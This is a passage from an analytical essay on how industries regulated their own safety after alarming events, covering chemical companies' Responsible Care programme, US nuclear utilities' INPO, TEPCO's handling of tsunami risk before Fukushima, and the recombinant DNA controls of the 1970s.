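| Instrumental variable, all accidents | 4.31% | 1.32% | −69% |
| Instrumental variable, accidents closest to the codes | 6.70% | 0.95% | −86% |

The 69% figure is statistically significant only at the 10% level (p between 0.05 and 0.10), which many researchers would not accept as evidence. The effect on fatal accidents was not significant even at that level.

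The size of the effect is even less certain. The last row of the table covers chemical leaks, fires, explosions and accidents involving breaches of rules related to the codes. These are a subset of all accidents, yet their estimated risk without the programme is 6.70%, compared with 4.31% for all accidents. A subset can't be more common than the whole, so at least one of these estimates must be wrong. The matching estimate is probably a safer guide to the size of the effect, and it still suggests fewer accidents.

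Any advantage seems to have faded. In 2014, Li and colleagues ran a similar analysis for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant difference in accidents between members and non-members. They also found no significant effect from outside certification, which the association approved in 2002 and required from 2005. The published study, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (2018), reached the same result with a smaller sample. The 2014 sample included only 150 accidents, so the analysis could easily have missed a modest benefit. Li and colleagues also suggest that the programme may have helped mainly in its early years, or that the rest of the industry caught up. By 2002 the association recognised that American regulation had caught up with its codes.

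The later data also raise a doubt about the original method. Between 1988 and 2001, companies with a high share of hazardous air pollutants joined more often, but Li and colleagues (2017) report in an appendix that such companies joined less often in their sample. Because the samples differ, this doesn't refute the earlier result, but it weakens the explanation of why companies joined.

The trade association now claims that its members are three times safer than chemical companies outside the association, according to 3E's *The American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program*. If that claim compares raw rates, it is no better evidence for the programme than the raw rates of the 1990s were against it.

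### Why safety and not pollution?

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the split by what companies had to do to keep each promise and what they saved by keeping it. Preventing accidents lowered insurance costs and legal liability, and much of the improvement required only managers' attention. Once executives cared, workers had good reason to cooperate, because accidents endangered them. Cutting pollution required redesigning a process or buying treatment equipment, and because many of the emissions were unregulated, a company that cut them often saved nothing.

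But if safety paid for itself, companies outside the programme should have pursued it too. Li and colleagues think they did, at least later on, and that this is why certification changed nothing. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran answer that managers overlook hazards even when fixing them would save money, and that an annual report signed by the chief executive makes a hazard harder to overlook. That could explain an early advantage that disappeared as other companies paid more attention.

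Other explanations are possible. In 1992 OSHA introduced new rules for preventing chemical accidents. The rules applied to members and non-members alike, but they may have had more effect at plants with dangerous processes, and members probably had more such plants. The researchers controlled for inspections and fines, which removes only part of this problem. Differences in reporting could also explain some of the split. A death is hard to hide, but an emissions figure depends on how carefully the factory estimates it, so if members reported more honestly than non-members, they would look dirtier without looking less safe.

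The best support for the cost explanation comes from the effects of certification by outsiders. Li and colleagues cite a companion study in which certification reduced emissions at members' plants relative to other chemical plants but had no detectable effect on accidents. Neither the 1992 rules nor a general improvement in the industry would easily produce that pattern. We would expect it if companies were already doing what was profitable and did the rest only when inspected.

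If so, the fall in accidents was a real benefit but only weak evidence of caution, because members gave up little to achieve it. Cutting pollution would have required a sacrifice, and for more than a decade after Bhopal the programme did not get members to make it.

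## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island and before Fukushima

Nuclear utilities share a reputation much as chemical companies do, because an accident at one reactor makes people afraid of all reactors. In the United States, the accident at Three Mile Island led utilities to set up a peer inspection system that still operates. In Japan, the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant put off safety measures for years before the accident there, partly because its managers expected the measures to frighten people.

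On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted after a cooling fault. A relief valve had stuck open, and the operators' errors made the accident worse. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, the plant released some radioactive gas, but not enough to give local residents a detectable extra dose. President Carter appointed a commission to investigate. The same year, the chief executives of the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

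### How INPO works

INPO inspects every American nuclear plant about once every two years. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other plants spends two weeks at the site, watching the work and reviewing the data. The team reports on the plant's strengths and weaknesses, and the plant's managers reply in writing with how they will address the weaknesses. Once a year, in a closed session, INPO shows the chief executives a ranking of the plants from best to worst, so some plant comes last even when the whole industry has improved.

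The chief executives must attend the meeting on plant evaluations, and those whose plants perform poorly must explain the problems and their plans to the others. Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal in 2010 that a call from the CEO of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had to be returned immediately. He said he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors and knew less about its coal-fired units.

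The inspections are private, so a manager can admit a fault to people who run similar reactors without telling the press. But the public cannot check how strict the inspections are.

Insurers that saw a bad evaluation could also charge the company more before it had an accident, though the evidence for this link is indirect. In 2010 the White House commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered recommending a body like INPO for offshore drilling. Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010) reported that such a body might share its evaluations with insurers and regulators.

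A utility that ignored its peers in INPO still had to satisfy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down. After the accident the NRC stationed inspectors permanently at every site, and it monitors the industry's accreditation of training programmes.

The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes the executives' belief that a disaster at any one plant would seriously harm the whole industry. A careful utility therefore had a selfish reason to help a careless one. In 2006, when Entergy's River Bend plant was having trouble controlling the reaction in its core, a manager from the rival company Exelon spent a week there advising the operators, with his superiors' support.

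### What improved

American reactors have become much more reliable since 1980. Most of the figures below come from *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020), which the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, compiled from INPO and NRC data. A scram is an emergency shutdown of a reactor.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic scrams a year at the median plant | 7.3 (1980) | 0 (2000) |
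| All unplanned scrams in the industry | 285 (1988) | 44 (2018) |
| Plant output as a share of the maximum possible | 62.7% (1980) | 93.4% (2018) |
| Average radiation dose per exposed worker | About 1980 | About one-eighth as high by 2020 |

Scrams are useful evidence because there are too few meltdowns to draw conclusions from. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) explains that scrams put extreme stress on equipment and so raise the risk of a serious accident. A plant that rarely has a scram also has fewer faults that could develop into a serious accident.

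Engineers can estimate the risk of a meltdown by combining the frequency of the events that could start one with the failure rates of the equipment that should stop it. The Nuclear Energy Institute did this for six common types of reactor, using the NRC's models and changing only the data. Between the early 1990s and about 2020, the estimated yearly chance of core damage fell by a factor of 4.3 on average. For one widespread Westinghouse design, it fell from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 69,000. The accuracy of these estimates depends on how completely the models list the things that can go wrong.

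### INPO, the regulator, experience or profit?

INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much because it inspects every plant, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members, as they did for Responsible Care. The NRC also became stricter at the same time. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat the accident as a natural experiment in which safety regulation suddenly and permanently tightened. The stricter rules helped to lengthen the average refuelling shutdown, during which crews also do maintenance, from 8 weeks to more than 14. Utilities lost electricity sales during the extra weeks, so the early changes did cost them money, but the government had imposed many of those changes.

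The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Status of Recommendations of the President's Commission*, a review published ten years after the accident, lists more of these requirements. Every utility had to have a simulator on which operators could practise handling malfunctions. The NRC raised the pass mark in its operator examinations, and plants modified their control rooms. These changes addressed the kind of human error that worsened the accident, and they would probably have reduced scrams even if INPO had never existed.

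Engineers also learned from experience. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”* points out that some of the most valuable lessons came from smaller incidents that received much less attention than the famous accidents. Public alarm can't explain what engineers learned from events that most people never heard about, although INPO helped spread those lessons among companies.

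Utilities also had a financial reason to improve. A reactor that stops unexpectedly earns nothing until it restarts, so better equipment and better-trained operators can pay for themselves. This may explain why the improvement continued for decades after the fear of 1979 had faded. But utilities had the same incentive before the accident, when their reactors were much less reliable, so profit alone doesn't explain why they improved when they did. A plausible explanation is that the accident and the regulator forced utilities to pay attention, INPO showed them how far behind the best plants they were, and the money made it easy to continue.

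### Safety issues left open

Critics thought the improvement had missed some of the most serious hazards. In 1996 the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, published *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, which used the NRC's records to find 76 high-priority safety improvements that utilities had not carried out, at 62 or more plants. The NRC had decided on some of these as early as 1978. It called an issue "resolved" once it had decided what to do, even if no plant had yet done it. At 80 reactors, the material meant to protect vital equipment from fire was flammable. Instead of replacing it, the plants had introduced "fire watches", which could detect a fire but not slow it.

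The group also complained that since 1984 the NRC had closed more than half of 62 high-priority issues without requiring any change. Some of those closures may have been justified, because an agency can study a possible danger and rightly conclude that plants need not act. The unimplemented improvements are harder to excuse, since the NRC had already decided that they were necessary.

Ivan Selin, a former chairman of the NRC, said that when the agency raised a problem with motor-operated valves, the industry denied the problem without investigating, and the NRC had to spend its own time and money proving it existed. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Walking a Nuclear Tightrope*, some reactors needed shutdowns of a year or more because their owners had let safety problems accumulate and the NRC had failed to notice. INPO's inspectors visited those plants too, so peer pressure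 was not enough to prevent the decline.

Several of the neglected items, such as fire barriers and backup diesel generators, matter mainly in an emergency, and fixing them does little for a plant's output in an ordinary year. If utilities improved fastest where safety also paid, as chemical companies seem to have done, we would expect scrams to fall while work on emergency equipment remained unfinished. Scrams did fall by about half between 1988 and 1996.

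### How reassurance became a claim of absolute safety

Japan's utilities neglected emergency equipment much more seriously. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off nearly all power and cooling at Fukushima Daiichi, and three reactor cores melted. The owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), at first said its staff could not have imagined such a tsunami, but by October 2012 it had changed its account. In a document for a new committee overseeing its reform, TEPCO (2012) admitted it had worried that measures against severe accidents (those that go beyond what the plant's designers planned for and can melt the core) would "exacerbate siting community and public anxiety and add momentum to anti-nuclear movements". It also admitted to a "latent fear" that it would have to shut its plants until the measures were ready.

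That fear had some basis. In August 2002 TEPCO disclosed that it had covered up problems found during its own reactor inspections, and it later admitted misconduct in an official leak test. The president and five other executives resigned, and employees visited every household near the plants to apologise. By April 2003 the company had shut down all of its reactors for checks, and managers had learned that losing public trust could stop the whole business.

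TEPCO responded by announcing every fault, however minor, writing thick manuals, and handling all faults in the same way. TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013) credits the new system with ending the habit of hiding faults, but concludes that the work took people and money away from preparing for a large accident. The disclosure rules covered only things that had already gone wrong, and not dangers that had yet to cause any trouble.

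TEPCO's official starting point with the public was that nuclear power is dangerous and that safety measures control the danger. But the company chose not to volunteer specific risks, so people heard mainly that the measures were in place and the plants were safe. In 2001 the electricity companies began a campaign to invite a million people to nuclear plants, and TEPCO had a script for employees from other departments who helped with such visits. After the Fukushima accident, some of them said they regretted telling visitors that nuclear power was "absolutely safe". A private investigation in 2012 called this belief the "absolute safety myth", according to Suzuki's *Creating the “shape of this country”*.

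Once a company has told its neighbours that a plant is completely safe, it has to explain why the plant needs any new safety measure and whether it is safe to run in the meantime. TEPCO's *Reassessment of Fukushima Nuclear Accident and Outline of Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2012) describes this problem. Staff thought that if they recognised a need for severe-accident measures, they could hardly go on explaining that the existing plant was completely safe. Opponents were already suing to revoke reactor permits, and the utilities worried that admitting such a need would help the opponents in court.

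This reasoning especially discouraged cheap, partial measures, because people would take a watertight door on a battery room as a sign that water might get that far. TEPCO's staff assumed that only perfect protection against a tsunami would satisfy local people and regulators, so they considered sea walls costing tens of billions of yen. The company later judged that waterproofing the battery rooms and preparing backup power might have prevented the worst of the disaster.

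The utilities' federation also strongly opposed a government plan to make severe-accident measures compulsory, partly because it feared the effect on a lawsuit over another company's reactor. A rule for all utilities would have spared any one of them from having to explain why it alone was adding protection. But plaintiffs could still have cited the rule in court as proof that the old plants were inadequate.

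### The 15.7-metre estimate

In July 2002 the government's earthquake research body said that a magnitude 8.2 earthquake could happen anywhere along a long stretch of the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. TEPCO had recently prepared the plant for a tsunami of up to 5.7 metres. In spring 2008, a firm working for TEPCO calculated that such an earthquake could cause a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres at the plant, which stood 10 metres above the sea.

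TEPCO's civil engineers concluded that the plant needed much stronger protection and began to study a sea wall and a breakwater. At a meeting on 31 July 2008, Sakae Muto, the second most senior manager in the nuclear division, decided instead to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question and to keep the existing design height until it answered. Makoto Takao, one of the engineers, later testified that he "lost heart". Takao's group manager regarded the decision as buying time. In 2009 the group proposed a team from several departments to work on countermeasures, but colleagues rejected that too. TEPCO did not set up such a team until August 2010.

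TEPCO did not announce the 15.7-metre estimate, although a coordinator whose job was to consider risks from local residents' point of view attended the internal discussion of it in June 2008. The company had decided to strengthen the coordinator's role in December 2007. According to TEPCO's 2013 plan, a major reason for keeping the estimate private was the former managers' fear that announcing an uncertain risk would make local people anxious and reduce the plants' output.

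In November 2010 TEPCO's nuclear risk committee considered severe accidents as a regulatory risk. It recorded the risk that the authorities might regulate such accidents, which could mean expensive equipment, changes to existing reactors and a revived lawsuit. Nobody submitted a scenario in which a severe accident happened. The company-wide risk committee received the entry in February 2011 and did not examine it from any other perspective.

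On 3 March 2011, eight days before the tsunami, TEPCO engineers met education ministry officials who were updating the government's earthquake assessment. A draft warned that huge tsunamis had struck the Miyagi and Fukushima coasts several times. Okuyama's *TEPCO and its governance* cites company records in which TEPCO's side said it did not intend to deny the science, but asked for changes because some people might quote the text to their own advantage. A revised draft on 8 March added that there was too little data to tell whether a certain kind of earthquake had recurred.

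### Fear of the public or pressure to keep running?

TEPCO's own plan also gives a less sympathetic explanation, that the company put output first. After the scandals and an earthquake in 2007 had reduced output, top management pressed the nuclear department to run its reactors more, and staff ranked work partly by whether it would prevent a long shutdown. The company was willing to spend tens of billions of yen on cracks in the steel shrouds inside its reactors because the cracks could force a long shutdown, though by its own account the work did not improve safety. It did not make the battery rooms watertight, because that would not raise output. The plan calls the result a "negative spiral", in which managers assumed that the plants were already safe and concentrated on keeping them running.

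Cost explains why managers were reluctant to build an enormous sea wall better than it explains why they failed to waterproof a room. Fear of admitting a danger explains that failure better, though overconfidence may be enough, since staff believed their 5.7-metre tsunami estimate was already cautious. The fear was also partly about money, since managers worried about public anxiety largely because anxious neighbours could keep a reactor shut, which would lose the company money.

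TEPCO wrote its statements about public anxiety after the disaster, when the government owned most of the company and new managers were judging the old ones. Companies may prefer to blame an anxious public rather than their own budgets. But the admissions could also hurt TEPCO in court. Okuyama reports that other departments fiercely opposed admitting that the disaster was partly man-made, which they thought would amount to "selling out" former executives who might face lawsuits. The risk entry of November 2010, written before the disaster, covers cost, regulation and lawsuits, but not public anxiety. The meeting of 3 March is the clearest evidence from before the tsunami that TEPCO worried about how opponents would use a warning.

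Testimony in the criminal trial of former executives, mostly from between 2017 and 2019, makes the decision of July 2008 look less like a response to public fear. One senior manager had told prosecutors that he felt a "strong sense of discomfort" with the 15.7-metre figure and thought it unrealistic to prepare for such a wave, though he admitted he had no particular scientific grounds. Okuyama thinks the main cause was the gap between the civil engineers, who understood tsunamis but had little influence, and the reactor engineers, who made the decisions. The civil engineers' manager even encouraged subordinates to take up smoking so they could meet senior people in the smoking room.

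The court acquitted the executives because it did not accept that they could have foreseen a huge tsunami. TEPCO still maintains in civil cases that its earlier precautions were appropriate. The acquittal doesn't settle whether managers were prudent or why they kept quiet.

The best outside support for TEPCO's admission comes from a commission that Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up after the disaster. The commission concluded, in a passage quoted by Suzuki, that because regulators and utilities had so consistently insisted nuclear power was safe, they shared an interest in avoiding shutdowns and lawsuits by anti-nuclear activists. They had repeatedly avoided, weakened or postponed any rule or finding that threatened the reactors' operation. The commission reported in July 2012, three months before TEPCO's admission.

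The evidence suggests that fear of the public's reaction helped cause TEPCO's silence about the estimate and the industry's resistance to new rules. It probably mattered less in the 2008 decision not to build defences, which also reflected cost, disbelief and the weak position of the engineers who understood the danger.

### Why the two countries differed

The Fukushima Daiichi accident happened even though the plant had received four peer reviews, two from the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which the industry formed after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, and two from a Japanese industry body. TEPCO's employees felt that following up the reviewers' criticisms got in the way of their normal work, and they seem to have concentrated on avoiding criticism rather than improving. In 2008 reviewers of TEPCO's head office recommended spreading safety culture more widely. The company adopted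 seven principles of safety culture and had staff chant them at morning meetings. In its yearly self-assessments, it continued to find no sign of decline. This was performative safety, though some of the people involved may have been sincere.

INPO's inspectors worked alongside a regulator that had just tightened its rules, while Japan's regulator had, in the Diet commission's view, effectively stopped overseeing the industry. American utilities also had less to lose by admitting faults. After Three Mile Island they could no longer claim that a serious accident was impossible, and a presidential commission had already published a long list of problems. A utility that retrained its operators was doing what everyone expected. TEPCO still claimed that its plants were completely safe, and admitting faults would have undermined that claim.

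Suzuki worries that Japan has since replaced the myth of absolute safety with another. After 2011 a new regulator imposed very strict requirements and, to avoid suspicion, insisted on holding its discussions with utilities in public. Utilities find it hard to propose changes publicly, and some executives told investigators that once a plant meets the requirements, neither side sees a need to do more. Meeting the requirements could then reassure people much as the old promise of absolute safety did.

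## Recombinant DNA in the 1970s

TEPCO's managers kept quiet about a danger partly because they expected it to frighten people. By contrast, molecular biologists in the early 1970s warned the public about their own experiments before most people had heard of them, and they stopped some of the work. When the public became alarmed two years later, many scientists fought to keep outsiders from making the rules.

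Recombinant DNA combines genes from different organisms. A researcher cuts out a gene with an enzyme, splices it into a carrier, or vector, such as a plasmid (a small ring of bacterial DNA), and puts the vector into another bacterium. As the bacterium multiplies, it copies the gene, and it may also make the protein that the gene encodes, such as insulin. Researchers usually used *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, explains that most researchers thought their laboratory strain, K-12, could no longer survive outside the laboratory, but microbiologists feared that it might come into contact with related bacteria in the gut. Bacteria might then spread genes from a cancer virus, or genes for a toxin or antibiotic resistance.

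### Experts' alarm and public alarm

Experts' alarm is worry among the people who work on a technology. It spreads through seminars, phone calls and journals rather than newspapers and protests. With recombinant DNA, it came before public alarm, and no accident caused it.

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. His graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course, and the instructor, Robert Pollack, phoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other scientists and suspended the experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Mertz had made suitable DNA by June 1972 and might have become the first person to clone a gene, but she destroyed the DNA. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer cloned genes that seemed less dangerous, and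 they later received the patent.

Laboratories had been careless until then. Fredrickson (1991) recalls in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that researchers handled viruses on open tables and sucked cultures into glass tubes by mouth, with only a cotton plug for protection. Many had trained in biochemistry and knew little about handling germs. Mertz remembered that in the early 1970s, as evidence grew that viruses might cause cancer, most virus researchers stopped pipetting by mouth and began to build safer laboratories. When Berg had his staff tested in 1973, none had fallen ill, but all had antibodies to SV40, which meant that the virus had infected them or at least entered their bodies.

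In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other viruses. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write safety guidelines. In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards. The NIH adopted the meeting's statement as interim rules and issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. Cambridge, Massachusetts, held its first public hearing on recombinant DNA research the same day.

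Public alarm therefore cannot have caused the 1974 pause, although the public was already uneasy about genetics. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes a debate about remaking human beings that began in the 1960s and influenced how people saw recombinant DNA. Mertz had taken a class at MIT that discussed such dangers. But the pause was about the risk of infection, which was not the main subject of that debate.

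Fear of what the public might later do affected the agreement at Asilomar. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers described the lawsuits that scientists could face, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might get the final say over their research. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH from 1975 to 1981, writes that the scientists "stiffened their resolve to close ranks" and show that they could finish what they had begun. The next day only four or five people voted against the final statement, including James Watson, who had signed the call for a pause seven months earlier.

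### Containment

The guidelines required stricter precautions for experiments that seemed more dangerous. Physical containment, which kept organisms inside the laboratory, had four levels, from P1, the least restrictive, to P4, a maximum-security laboratory. Biological containment meant using bacteria and vectors too weak to survive or spread if they escaped. At Asilomar, one group of researchers designed a safer vector overnight.

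Biological containment can work even when people are careless, because a crippled bacterium is less dangerous even if someone spills it. But someone had to show that it was crippled, so the NIH's director had to certify each new vector before anyone could use it. The guidelines covered research at institutions that took NIH money, and a laboratory that broke them could lose its grants, but they did not bind private companies.

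### The Cambridge hearings

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in a crowded part of Cambridge. Its newspaper notice of a public meeting in February 1976 mentioned renovation and research on viruses and plasmids, but not recombinant DNA (Scheffler 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*). Several Harvard biologists objected to the laboratory, and scientists who worried about its safety invited a city councillor to a university meeting. On 8 June the *Boston Phoenix* ran the cover story "Biohazards at Harvard". Mayor Alfred Vellucci called a hearing.

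Scientists had mostly discussed the danger to laboratory workers or to the world in general, but Vellucci asked about the people living near the laboratory. The city's sewers overflowed into the river, and Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group, warned that the laboratory's exhaust would blow towards a daycare centre.

The council stopped recombinant DNA research in the city for three months, later extended to six, and appointed a board of residents to study it. Its members included clerical workers, physicians, neighbourhood leaders and a former mayor. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, deliberated for another 25 hours, and unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. In February 1977 the council adopted nearly all the board's recommendations.

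The new ordinance made the NIH guidelines city law, banned P4 experiments and created a city committee to oversee the universities' safety committees. According to the National Library of Medicine, it also required the university committees to include laboratory technicians and required workers to have specific safety training.

The training and the seats for technicians are the clearest improvements from public alarm, because the federal rules did not require them. They also met a known need. In spring 1976 the MIT chapter of Science for the People had surveyed 150 technicians, students and others and drawn attention to poor training, a lack of clean places to eat and the lack of any system for enforcing safe practice. The ordinance's effect on technicians' health is unknown, since the histories of the episode give no figures for infections before and after it.

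The rules also delayed research. David Baltimore, an MIT biologist who had helped organise Asilomar, complained to the university that the city had forbidden work the NIH allowed. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. Harvard biologists borrowed bench space at MIT and in New York while they waited for their laboratory. Walter Gilbert of Harvard took some experiments to Porton Down, a British biological warfare centre with a P4 laboratory, so moving the work did not avoid containment.

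### The San Francisco breach

Gilbert was racing a group at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) to clone the gene for insulin. The UCSF group wanted to use a new vector called pBR322, which worked better than the permitted ones. In January 1977 the NIH's advisory committee approved it provisionally, but the director had not yet certified it. Axel Ullrich, a young German researcher at UCSF, heard the news through two phone calls and took "approved" to mean that he could begin. A colleague cloned another rat gene with the same vector.

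Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* describes in detail what followed and reprints part of a 1995 court decision about the resulting patent. On 4 February, Ullrich and others learned at a laboratory meeting that the NIH had not certified pBR322. They made no new clones but kept growing and testing the ones they had until at least 3 March. By then, Ullrich had confirmed that one contained the rat insulin gene. The university's safety committee later found "no satisfactory explanation" for the delay.

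Howard Goodman, who ran the laboratory, began talking to companies within days. After a call to the biotechnology company Genentech on 15 March, Goodman's notes read: "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." William Rutter, the department's chairman, phoned the NIH's deputy director. Rutter later testified that he chose his words "to convey the fact, but not to create a need to disclose". By Rutter's account, the two agreed that the clones should be destroyed but that nobody needed to report the matter formally. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March.

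The NIH certified a different vector, pMB9, on 18 April. Three weeks later the group submitted a paper to *Science* in which it said it had cloned the gene with pMB9. The trial judge concluded that the data had come from the forbidden vector. Ullrich had kept the purified DNA, and several of the published fragments started and stopped at the same points as those in his earlier notes, which was very unlikely to happen by chance. The judge refused to enforce the patent. An appeals court reversed that part of the ruling in 1997 because it considered the breach irrelevant to whether the invention deserved a patent.

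Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, exposed the breach. The chairman of the university's safety committee had heard rumours from a technician in May, but the committee never learned enough to realise that anyone had broken the rules. When Wade phoned the NIH office in charge of the guidelines in September, its director apparently did not know about the breach. Wade's article led to Senate hearings, but the university and the NIH took no further action.

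Competition explains much of this. Laboratories were racing day by day, while the advisory committee met four times a year. The group had earlier delayed its work to wait for a better vector, so it did not simply ignore the rules. It knowingly broke them only after an honest mistake had brought it close to success.

Public alarm may have encouraged the silence by giving the scientists a reason to fear exposure. Congress was considering strict laws that spring, and Cook-Deegan thinks news of the breach might have helped to pass one. But Goodman's notes are about patents and money, and those motives would have existed without any public outcry, although the rule that was broken might not have.

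The breach does not seem to have endangered anyone. Tests finished in May 1977 showed that pBR322 was safer than the alternatives, and the NIH certified it in July, but the researchers did not have the test results in February.

### Were other laboratories careful?

Cook-Deegan found no known violation of the 1974 pause and thinks scientists mostly respected the later guidelines. They did so at first because they feared the hazard, and soon also because a scandal could threaten the whole field. Privately funded researchers often followed the guidelines voluntarily.

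Scientists who broke the pause would also have struggled to benefit from doing so. Scientists get credit by publishing, which would have revealed the breach. In 1974 they had no permitted version of the experiment to report instead, as researchers in San Francisco did in 1977.

The evidence on scientists' daily habits is thinner and less flattering. Yi quotes a writer who spent about three months in Boyer's laboratory at UCSF during the insulin race and reported that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Before the pause, an NIH virologist named Andrew Lewis had worried about sharing hybrid viruses he had studied, and the NIH began requiring recipients to sign an agreement about precautions. Fredrickson notes that a number of recipients failed to keep the agreement.

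Two other cases became public. At Harvard, the Environmental Defense Fund used a freedom-of-information request to show that the biochemist Charles Thomas had no formal safety agreement on file with the NIH. Thomas openly called the dangers imaginary, but investigators found that the problem was paperwork, and none of the laboratory members they interviewed said that he had broken the safety rules. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without his university's approval, after telling both patients that he would not. He lost his department chairmanship and several grants.

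Outsiders or rumours brought all three cases to light. In October 1977 the historian Everett Mendelsohn told The Harvard Crimson that Harvard depended totally on scientists regulating themselves to prevent a breach like San Francisco's. The short list of known violations is some evidence of good behaviour, but a system that relied on reporters and gossip would have missed many small violations.

### Lobbying and looser rules

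Some of the scientists who had raised the alarm soon turned against the controls. At the Asilomar conference, Watson called for an end to the pause. From 1977 on, members of Congress introduced about 16 bills to regulate the research, none of which passed. Harlyn Halvorson, a former president of the American Society for Microbiology, led a lobbying campaign against the bills, and Cohen also actively opposed legislation.

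Lobbying was only one reason. The NIH committee had started work and added nonscientist members, and the first cloned genes made the benefits easier to see. The danger also began to look smaller. Experts meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that the K-12 strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut germ. Other researchers showed that bacteria exchange genes in nature. Biologists also discovered that most animal genes contain extra stretches of DNA that bacteria cannot process, so a random animal gene would probably do nothing in *E. coli*.

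The NIH began to relax the guidelines at the end of 1978. By early 1979 Maxine Singer, one of the first scientists to call for caution, was complaining that the process was too slow. In 1980 and 1981 some of the Asilomar organisers wanted to replace the remaining rules with a voluntary code. By about 1982 the NIH had left most of the oversight to local institutions.

These rules loosened as evidence accumulated, whereas the drug companies' caution after serious errors faded with time. The people judging the evidence wanted looser rules, which is a reason to suspect their judgment, but the feared epidemics have not appeared. Their absence does not show whether the precautions worked, because careful and careless laboratories would have had the same record if the bacteria were never dangerous.

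LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the NIH committee, estimates in the foreword to Fredrickson's later memoir that the episode set research back by two or three years at most. He thinks the delay was reasonable given what people knew in 1975. He also faults the first guidelines for lacking a clear procedure for revision, which meant that proposals to loosen a rule could look like attempts to break it.

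### Why companies wanted the rules back

Private companies had more freedom to avoid the controls. Genentech chose an industrial district in South San Francisco partly because it worried that other towns would demand regulation. The NIH guidelines required a P4 laboratory for cloning the natural human insulin gene, because human DNA might contain unknown and harmful sequences. Boyer, one of Genentech's founders, avoided this requirement in 1977 by hiring chemists to build an artificial gene instead. One of them, Arthur Riggs, later said that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan".

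An artificial gene contains only what its designers put in it, so Genentech's use of one removed much of the feared hazard as well as the paperwork. Like the makers of CT scanners, the company had found a design that reduced the risk people were worried about. In 1978 it became the first to make human insulin in bacteria.

In Massachusetts, companies came to prefer being regulated. Scheffler describes how Biogen, which Gilbert had helped to found, looked for an American site in 1980. One investor warned against Cambridge because of its rules. But the company's scientists wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and nearby towns without rules turned out to be less predictable. Biogen's finance director argued that Cambridge had already been through the dispute. Another company, the Genetics Institute, tried neighbouring Somerville, where 200 residents came to a meeting and the city considered banning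 the work.

When Biogen wrote to Cambridge about its plans, it pointed out that the city no longer had any rules on recombinant DNA. A 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed the 1977 one, and the city's oversight committee had lost so many members that by spring 1979 it could not function. Harvard and MIT still had to follow the NIH guidelines, but the local safeguards that followed the crowded council hearings of 1976 had lapsed within two years.

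Biogen then helped the city write new rules. It agreed to sterilise its waste, monitor its workers' health and pay for inspections. It refused only to reapply for its permit every year, because the city could then have shut a plant that had cost millions to build. The council passed the revised ordinance in 1981 by eight votes to one, with Vellucci against.

MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) explains why regulatory certainty mattered so much. Investors might back an exciting discovery, but a bank lending money for a factory wanted to know the company would still have its permits and sewer connections in ten years. By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had passed their own rules, often at the request of the industry and property developers.

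Residents seem to have relaxed as well. When Biogen asked in 1982 to build a larger plant, nobody came to the hearings to object. By then the company was also promising jobs and tax revenue to a city that had lost many of its factories, which won over even Vellucci. But not everyone was fully reassured. After a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink in June 1982, the company's president had to sample water from the sewers and answer to city officials. Another time, the fire brigade refused to enter the building when an alarm went off.

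Scheffler's research shows that clear local rules can attract a feared industry, and that a company may defend those rules once it has invested under them. The research does not measure whether laboratories in Cambridge were safer than those in California. The spill suggests that training and inspections did not prevent every mistake, though the rules gave the city the standing to demand answers.

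### Two readings of Asilomar

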